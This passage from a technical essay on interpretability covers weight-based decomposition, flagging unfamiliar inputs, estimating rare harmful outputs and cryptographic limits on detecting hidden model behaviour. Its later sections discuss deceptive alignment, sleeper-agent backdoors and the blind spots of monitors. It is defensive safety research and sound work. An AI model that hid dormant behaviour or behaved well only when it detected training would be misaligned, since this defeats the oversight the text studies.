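For a second mechanism that writes $c = (c_1, c_2)$, the subcomponent in use can absorb $c_1$, and the smallest possible remainder has size $|c_2|$. The remainder therefore shows only the part of the mechanism that writes in a new direction. In a larger matrix, the subcomponents in use might together write in every direction, and they could then completely absorb a mechanism that reads from an unused direction, without changing the matrix's output on the data. This isn't always possible. In one attention layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the four matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 subcomponents in use, far fewer than the 768 dimensions they write to.

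An experiment on a toy network supports part of this reasoning. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed a network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, using data in which only one input was ever active. The subcomponent in use was correct for that input and arbitrary for the other four. Many unused subcomponents also had nonzero weights for the other four inputs, as expected if they held what the data didn't require.

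### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents and left out the token embeddings, which contain more than half of the parameters. Of the subcomponents, 9,972 were in use, meaning each had an average importance above one millionth. The model needed about 205 of them at each token.

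The researchers tested how well the subcomponents predict text without $\Delta$. They report the loss, which is lower for better predictions, and the "pretraining compute recovered". A value of 10% means the subcomponents predict as well as the original model did after a tenth of its training.

| Which subcomponents stay | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
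| Unimportant ones by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All, scaled by importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random removal does less damage than removing every unimportant subcomponent, probably because about half of each one remains on average. An earlier SAE with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their result favourable by comparison because they replaced all the decomposed matrices at once. They caution that the figures are comparable only if both models used their training compute about equally well.

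The decomposition did much worse when the researchers searched for damaging removals. The search could remove only what the importance network had marked as removable, and it used one set of values for $r$ across a whole batch of 128 passages. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the two longest searches made the predictions much worse than uninformed guessing.

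Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but they think requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise. If 10,000 of them each add noise of size $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, most of it cancels, leaving a total of about $100\varepsilon$. But a search that removes only the negative contributions leaves about $5{,}000\varepsilon$, enough to change the output even though the network wasn't relying on any of these mechanisms. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the removals that someone might realistically want to make.

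An importance of zero therefore suggests only that removing a subcomponent, by itself or in a random mixture, does little on this input. Some mixtures of such subcomponents still matter a great deal.

The subcomponents in use seem meaningful. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a test where a language model had to pick out the passage that didn't belong with the others, they scored about as well as transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The researchers also made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces by altering the write direction of one subcomponent that responds to an emoticon's first character. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they deliberately chose an easy case.

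These descriptions still come from texts that activate the subcomponents, as with an SAE. The division also depends on which mechanisms the model uses separately on the data. VPD can find mechanisms that are needed on almost every token, such as two subcomponents in the model's second layer that make it attend to recent tokens and are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. But if several such mechanisms are needed on exactly the same tokens, their importances can't distinguish them. The division also depends partly on chance. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that in two decompositions of the same model with different seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism of rank two or more can be split into rank-one parts in many equally valid ways.

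### What the unused subcomponents might be

Almost 29,000 subcomponents, about three quarters of the total, were unused. Bushnaq and colleagues see them as spare capacity. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and in each run between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Reconstruction quality also stayed about the same. In transcoders, the number of active latents grew roughly in proportion to the total. The researchers conclude that VPD doesn't split features into ever narrower ones when given more subcomponents, and they report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed.

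Either these runs found nearly all the mechanisms that the model uses on the data, or VPD doesn't learn the rarer ones however much room it has. The loss itself shouldn't rule out rare mechanisms. Suppose the network needs a mechanism on a share $p$ of tokens, and removing it there changes the predictions by $D$. Marking it as important is worthwhile if

$$\beta_R\,pD > p\left[\beta_I + \beta_F\log_2(1+pN)\right],$$

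where the $\beta$s are the weights of the reconstruction, importance and frequency terms. The factor $p$ cancels, and what is left on the right is slightly smaller for rare mechanisms. Because there are subcomponents to spare, common mechanisms don't crowd out rare ones as they do in an SAE with too few latents. But VPD still learns only from batches that contain the mechanism, so it will learn rare ones slowly and absent ones not at all.

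The number of unused subcomponents doesn't show why they are unused. Some may have weights near zero, while others may hold weights that the network doesn't use on this data. A few might serve mechanisms that are too rare to count. For example, a subcomponent with importance 1 once in ten million tokens has an average importance far below the threshold of one in a million.

The size of a subcomponent, $\lVert U_c\rVert\,\lVert V_c\rVert$, would identify the empty ones, but two large unused subcomponents could also cancel each other out. It is safer to subtract only the subcomponents in use:

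$$R = W - \sum_{c\ \text{in use}} U_cV_c^\top$$

$R$ combines $\Delta$ with the unused subcomponents, so it doesn't matter which of the two contains the leftover weights. If $R$ is large, the matrix contains something that the network doesn't need on the dataset. That could be a dormant mechanism, but it could also be noise left over from the network's random initial weights. If $R$ is small, a dormant mechanism could still be inside a subcomponent with a harmless description, as in the layer where both mechanisms write to the same place.

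Removing $\Delta$ raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so $\Delta$ has little effect on predictions for text like the training data. But this test would not detect a mechanism in $\Delta$ that such text never activates.

### Decomposing a model for chosen inputs

VPD requires a lot of computing power, and the largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is tiny by current standards. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by looking only for the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen target data. They train on this data and on general text at the same time. On target data, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions even if $\Delta$ is removed. On general text, $\Delta$ always stays in full, so mechanisms that the model uses only on general text can remain in $\Delta$ without a subcomponent.

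For CSS, the language that styles web pages, this method found 1,638 subcomponents in the same four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS but failed on every other language tested.

The general text mattered in an experiment with a larger model, which had 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The target data were two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". When the researchers removed the subcomponents specific to one prompt, the model could no longer complete it, but its other predictions hardly changed. When they decomposed the model without the general text, the subcomponents reproduced both completions just as well, but removing any of them had large side effects on other text. This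 happened because the target data did not constrain how the subcomponents behaved on other inputs.

So targeted decomposition makes the list of mechanisms depend more on the choice of data, while the general text makes the listed mechanisms more reliable outside the target. Targeted decomposition also makes $\Delta$ useless as a warning sign. A large $\Delta$ would be a reason to look further in a full decomposition, but in a targeted one $\Delta$ is meant to contain most of the network, so a dormant mechanism would be mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones.

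Narrow data also lead the method to merge mechanisms. When targeted at the two import prompts, it found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, whereas the same prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to mechanisms that are always active together on the target data, and advise choosing data varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest.

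Vigouroux and Sharkey also describe a kind of omission that more data might not fix. If a network has two mechanisms that can each do the same job, the importance term favours marking only one as important. The other is then missing from the list even though it is active on the data. They built a toy network that had learned to copy a token in two separate layers, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. In the language models, they found preliminary evidence of missing duplicates for CSS but not for the import prompts. They note that full decompositions have the same problem. A model with a missed duplicate could keep an ability that researchers believe they have removed.

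### Tying components to activations

An outside test suggests that VPD may not yet work on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models and had a language model pick out the passage that didn't belong, a task where random guessing scores 20%. VPD's subcomponents scored 37% on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3 8B. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised the GPT-2 score to 53% but hardly helped with the other two. Removing the subcomponents most closely tied to a chosen feature affected that feature no more selectively than removing random ones.

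Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method, and they used a smaller importance network than Bushnaq and colleagues did. They also decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of them together. The poor scores may therefore be due to the setup as well as the size of the models. Even so, the results for the four-layer model may not carry over to models more than a hundred times larger.

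Their alternative gives each component a partner among the features of an SAE-like encoder, and a component is active only when its partner is. If $s_c$ is the strength of feature $c$, the components reproduce the matrix's output as

$$\hat y = \sum_{c:\,s_c>0} (v_c^\top x)\,u_c.$$

Training minimises both the error in $\hat y$ and the encoder's error in rebuilding the activations. The components scored 68%, 62% and 57% on the three models, and removing them had much more selective effects than removing random ones.

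This variant depends more on data than VPD does, because Cao and colleagues dropped the training terms that reward robustness to removals and a small $\Delta$. They had tried adding these terms to a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of their method. On Qwen, the transcoder's score fell from 60% to 36% with the $\Delta$ term and to 22% with random removals. They still believe training for removals could make components more independent of one another, but leave this to future work.

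Without the leftover term, $W$ affects the training only through its outputs on the dataset, which had two billion tokens in their experiments. In the layer with two mechanisms, this method would find the first mechanism and return the same components whatever the second one wrote, just as an SAE does. Subtracting the components from $W$ afterwards could leave a large difference even if the layer had no dormant mechanism, because nothing in the training encourages the components to add up to $W$.

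## Estimating and detecting what a catalogue lacks

Researchers have not yet been able to show that any catalogue, whether derived from activations or weights, is complete. People who have to rely on an incomplete catalogue can still try to limit the consequences by checking, while the model is in use, whether each input resembles the analysis data. They can also estimate how often the model will fail, or prove an upper limit on that rate, regardless of which mechanism causes the failures.

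### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

The remainder $\mathbf{e}$ is the part of an activation that an SAE doesn't reconstruct. If it is much larger than usual, the activation contains something the latents can't represent, and a monitor could flag the input for a person to review.

A small remainder is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. If an unseen feature adds 1% to an activation's squared length, the unexplained share rises from 35% to about 36%, which is probably within the normal variation between tokens. The SAE may also reconstruct the missing feature from latents with overlapping directions, giving a small error but a wrong description. A dormant mechanism may even respond only to familiar features and leave $\mathbf{e}$ at zero, as in the earlier example with the year 2024 and a request for code.

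In that example the combination of features was new, so a monitor might notice an unusual pattern of latents. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this idea on two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained SAEs on several layers of each network and computed the average latent strengths $\mu_{c,l}$ for every class $c$ and layer $l$. If a new image has latent strengths $z_l$ and the network assigns it to class $\hat c$, its score is the average cosine similarity over the set of layers $L$:

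$$S = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

A low score marks the image as unlike the data used to train both the network and the SAEs.

On the newer of the two networks, a vision transformer, the method let through 26% of images with unfamiliar content when its threshold was set to let through 95% of familiar images. The best of seven older methods let through 34%. The 26% is an average, and the rate varied widely between image collections. The method let through only 3.5% of handwritten digits, but 84% of the images in a collection chosen to resemble the familiar classes. On the other network, it did about as well as the best older method.

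Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe the latents and judge whether the descriptions of the most active latents fitted each image. The descriptions fitted unfamiliar images less often than familiar ones, especially in later layers, so they were less reliable on the kind of input that the monitor is supposed to flag.

The threshold guarantees a false alarm rate of about 5% as long as ordinary inputs stay the same, but it doesn't limit the miss rate, which depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. Even with the rates in this study, the monitor would be hard to use for rare dangers. Suppose one input in a million activates an unseen mechanism and the monitor misses 26% of such inputs. Among a million inputs, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms and have a 74% chance of catching the one that activates the mechanism.

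The study covers only images, and text has no fixed classes to compare with. New combinations of latents are also common in text. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million alive latents, which form about 72 trillion possible pairs. A sample of 400 million tokens with 300 active latents per token can contain at most 18 trillion of these pairs, so a monitor that flagged every new pair would probably flag a lot of harmless text.

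### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask how likely a random input is to make a model produce a particular output. Answering this requires precise definitions of the output and the input distribution, but not a catalogue.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words. The rare outputs they chose were tokens that a model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for random inputs to be of much use. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities.

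One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, where the output is common, and corrects for the difference. If $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's top token and $t$ is the target, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 1% of inputs from $q$ produce the token, and that each of these is a million times likelier under $q$ than under $p$. The estimate is then $0.01\times10^{-6}$, or one in 100 million. To construct $q$, Wu and Hilton used gradients, in one version with swaps like those of GCG. If the search finds no input that produces the token, the estimate is zero.

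Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. Its better version records the final activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, giving 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent.

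Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in these tests, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it can be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output. They give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

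The comparison depended on a correction that isn't available in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without this correction. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. The paper's own method moves a set of activations towards the target in stages and multiplies together the fractions that pass each stage. Nine stages that each let a tenth through would give an estimate of one in a billion. On a logarithmic scale, this method had smaller errors than extrapolation for all three models, but extrapolation did better when the score heavily penalised underestimates.

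Both methods model the final activations from samples, so, like a catalogue, they can miss a dormant mechanism. An estimate based on the weights could avoid this problem. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Wu and colleagues (2026) that estimates rare events without samples, but so far only for wide networks with random weights and inputs from a normal distribution.

The estimates also hold only for the chosen distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest one broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. Their models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if every token were equally likely, a given five-token trigger at a given position would have a probability of about $4\times10^{-24}$. That is far below the range in which anyone has tested these methods on trained language models.

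### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use realistic queries to larger models. For each query $x$, they measure $p(x)$, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request every time in a small test and still have a measurable chance of complying. They then forecast the highest $p(x)$ among $n$ queries after testing far fewer than $n$.

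They convert each probability into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries with a score above $\psi$ follows

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

when $\psi$ is high. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the forecast

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

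On this line, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$, the exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. The forecast is then $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 10,000 and about 0.2% for the worst in 100,000.

The researchers tested this on Claude models, using queries written by another model to seek instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. From at most 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among up to 90,000 was to produce a harmful output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute than sampling whole responses.

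Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test queries and the later ones from the same distribution, so they didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour. Even without such a change, the forecast can underestimate risk if the test queries miss a rare group of inputs on which the model does badly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show this in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, and also show that the method tends to overestimate risk in typical cases, which is the safer mistake.

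One experiment used a small agent that crosses a grid, with traps in only 0.15% of the layouts. The evaluation set was so small that it would contain no layouts with traps about 86% of the time, while the larger deployment set would almost always contain at least one. Another experiment tested a language model that had to keep a password secret. In one illustrative case, the worst prompt was forecast to have a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%.

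Schwarzer and Niekum then fine-tuned the models to make their failures easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared error for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60. But the training included the rare adversarial prompts, so the result applies to a kind of failure the developers already knew how to produce.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a version of the model in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri used one in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026) to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests. (A rollout is one complete response.) Their version was a copy of Qwen without the refusal direction. At each token they mixed the two models' scores, giving the original a weight of $\alpha$ and the copy $1-\alpha$.

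Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rose. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, extending the line gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model, at $\alpha = 1$.

In their main test, Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method ranked the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This saving applies only to ranking, and the estimated rates could still be inaccurate. They report that importance sampling with a modified model, the approach in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), had reduced the sampling needed by a factor of 10 to 20 in earlier work.

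A commenter on the post described a case in which the extrapolation would go wrong. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". As the share of the less safe version grows, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extrapolating back to the original model therefore gives a rate of one insult in a million responses, about a tenth of the true rate.

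In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning, amplify a rare failure by reversing the change until the failure is common, and extrapolate back to estimate its original rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly, including rates of about one in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B. They found a similar problem when the models wrote longer pieces of code, because the failures took several forms and amplification didn't always reproduce them all. To avoid large errors, they had to use a different estimate from the same responses.

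These methods estimate how often a failure occurs on given prompts. If the failure depends on a trigger that none of the prompts contain, a more accurate estimate won't reveal it.

### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used explanations of how a network works to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and returns a worst-case bound.

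An omission is less dangerous in an explanation used to prove a bound on a model's performance than it is in a catalogue. If the explanation leaves out a mechanism, the proof still has to allow for the worst that the unexplained weights could do, so the bound is weaker but still true. Gross and colleagues found that researchers can use the tightness of a bound to grade how faithful an explanation is.

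The networks in the study were transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. That takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, but more than $10^{36}$ for lists of 20. A shorter proof covers many lists at once by using an explanation of how the network works, for example that it attends to the largest number and copies it. This proof bounds the size of the remaining terms instead of computing them exactly.

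These limits weaken the bound. Suppose that the correct answer leads the next best by 5, and that 100 small terms can each change the lead by up to 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically change the lead by no more than about 1. A proof that treats the terms separately has to allow for all of them reducing the lead, by a total of 10, so it can't certify an answer that is almost certainly right. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such structureless errors as a key obstacle. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, an approach similar to the independence assumption in Wu and Hilton's extrapolation, but this would give up the certainty of a proof.

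A bound on accuracy is also a bound on an average. If the verifier proves an accuracy of 99.9% on the 17 million lists, the network could still be wrong on 17,000 of them, and a dormant mechanism could cause all of these errors. A safety claim would need a bound that holds for each input.

It would also need a formal definition of harm. Wu and Hilton note that researchers could define buggy code as whatever GPT-4 judges buggy. That definition works for estimating probabilities, but a proof would then have to cover GPT-4 as well.

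### A cryptographic limit

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours in a model cannot be detected efficiently. Better catalogues, weight-based analysis or monitoring therefore cannot produce an efficient test that works on every model, including models designed to pass it.

The theorem's implications for mechanisms that arise in ordinary training are less clear, because it concerns deliberate concealment. Gradient descent strengthens a mechanism when doing so lowers the loss on some training examples, so a mechanism that is dormant on the analysis data was probably active somewhere in the training data. A developer who has kept that data would then have inputs that activate it. Finding them among trillions of tokens may take a great deal of compute, but it doesn't require solving a cryptographic problem. Accidental interactions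 between features are an exception, because they may never have been active in training.

Detection can still be infeasible when a model contains no secret. The model that outputs hashes has none, yet nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Gradient descent would probably struggle to learn such a function from examples, because a partly correct version scores no better than a random one. This suggests that such mechanisms are rare, but nobody has proved that ordinary training avoids them.

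The most difficult case is a model that conceals behaviour no person planted. Wu and Hilton discuss how this could happen through deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only then. Behaviour hidden from ordinary tests might still be detectable by other methods, since a simple probe detected the behaviour planted in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

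What can be detected also depends on who is checking the model. A company that downloads a model from someone it doesn't trust can't rule out the kind of concealment the theorem describes. A developer who ran the training and kept the data has more evidence to examine, and is more likely to be limited by the resources needed to search it.
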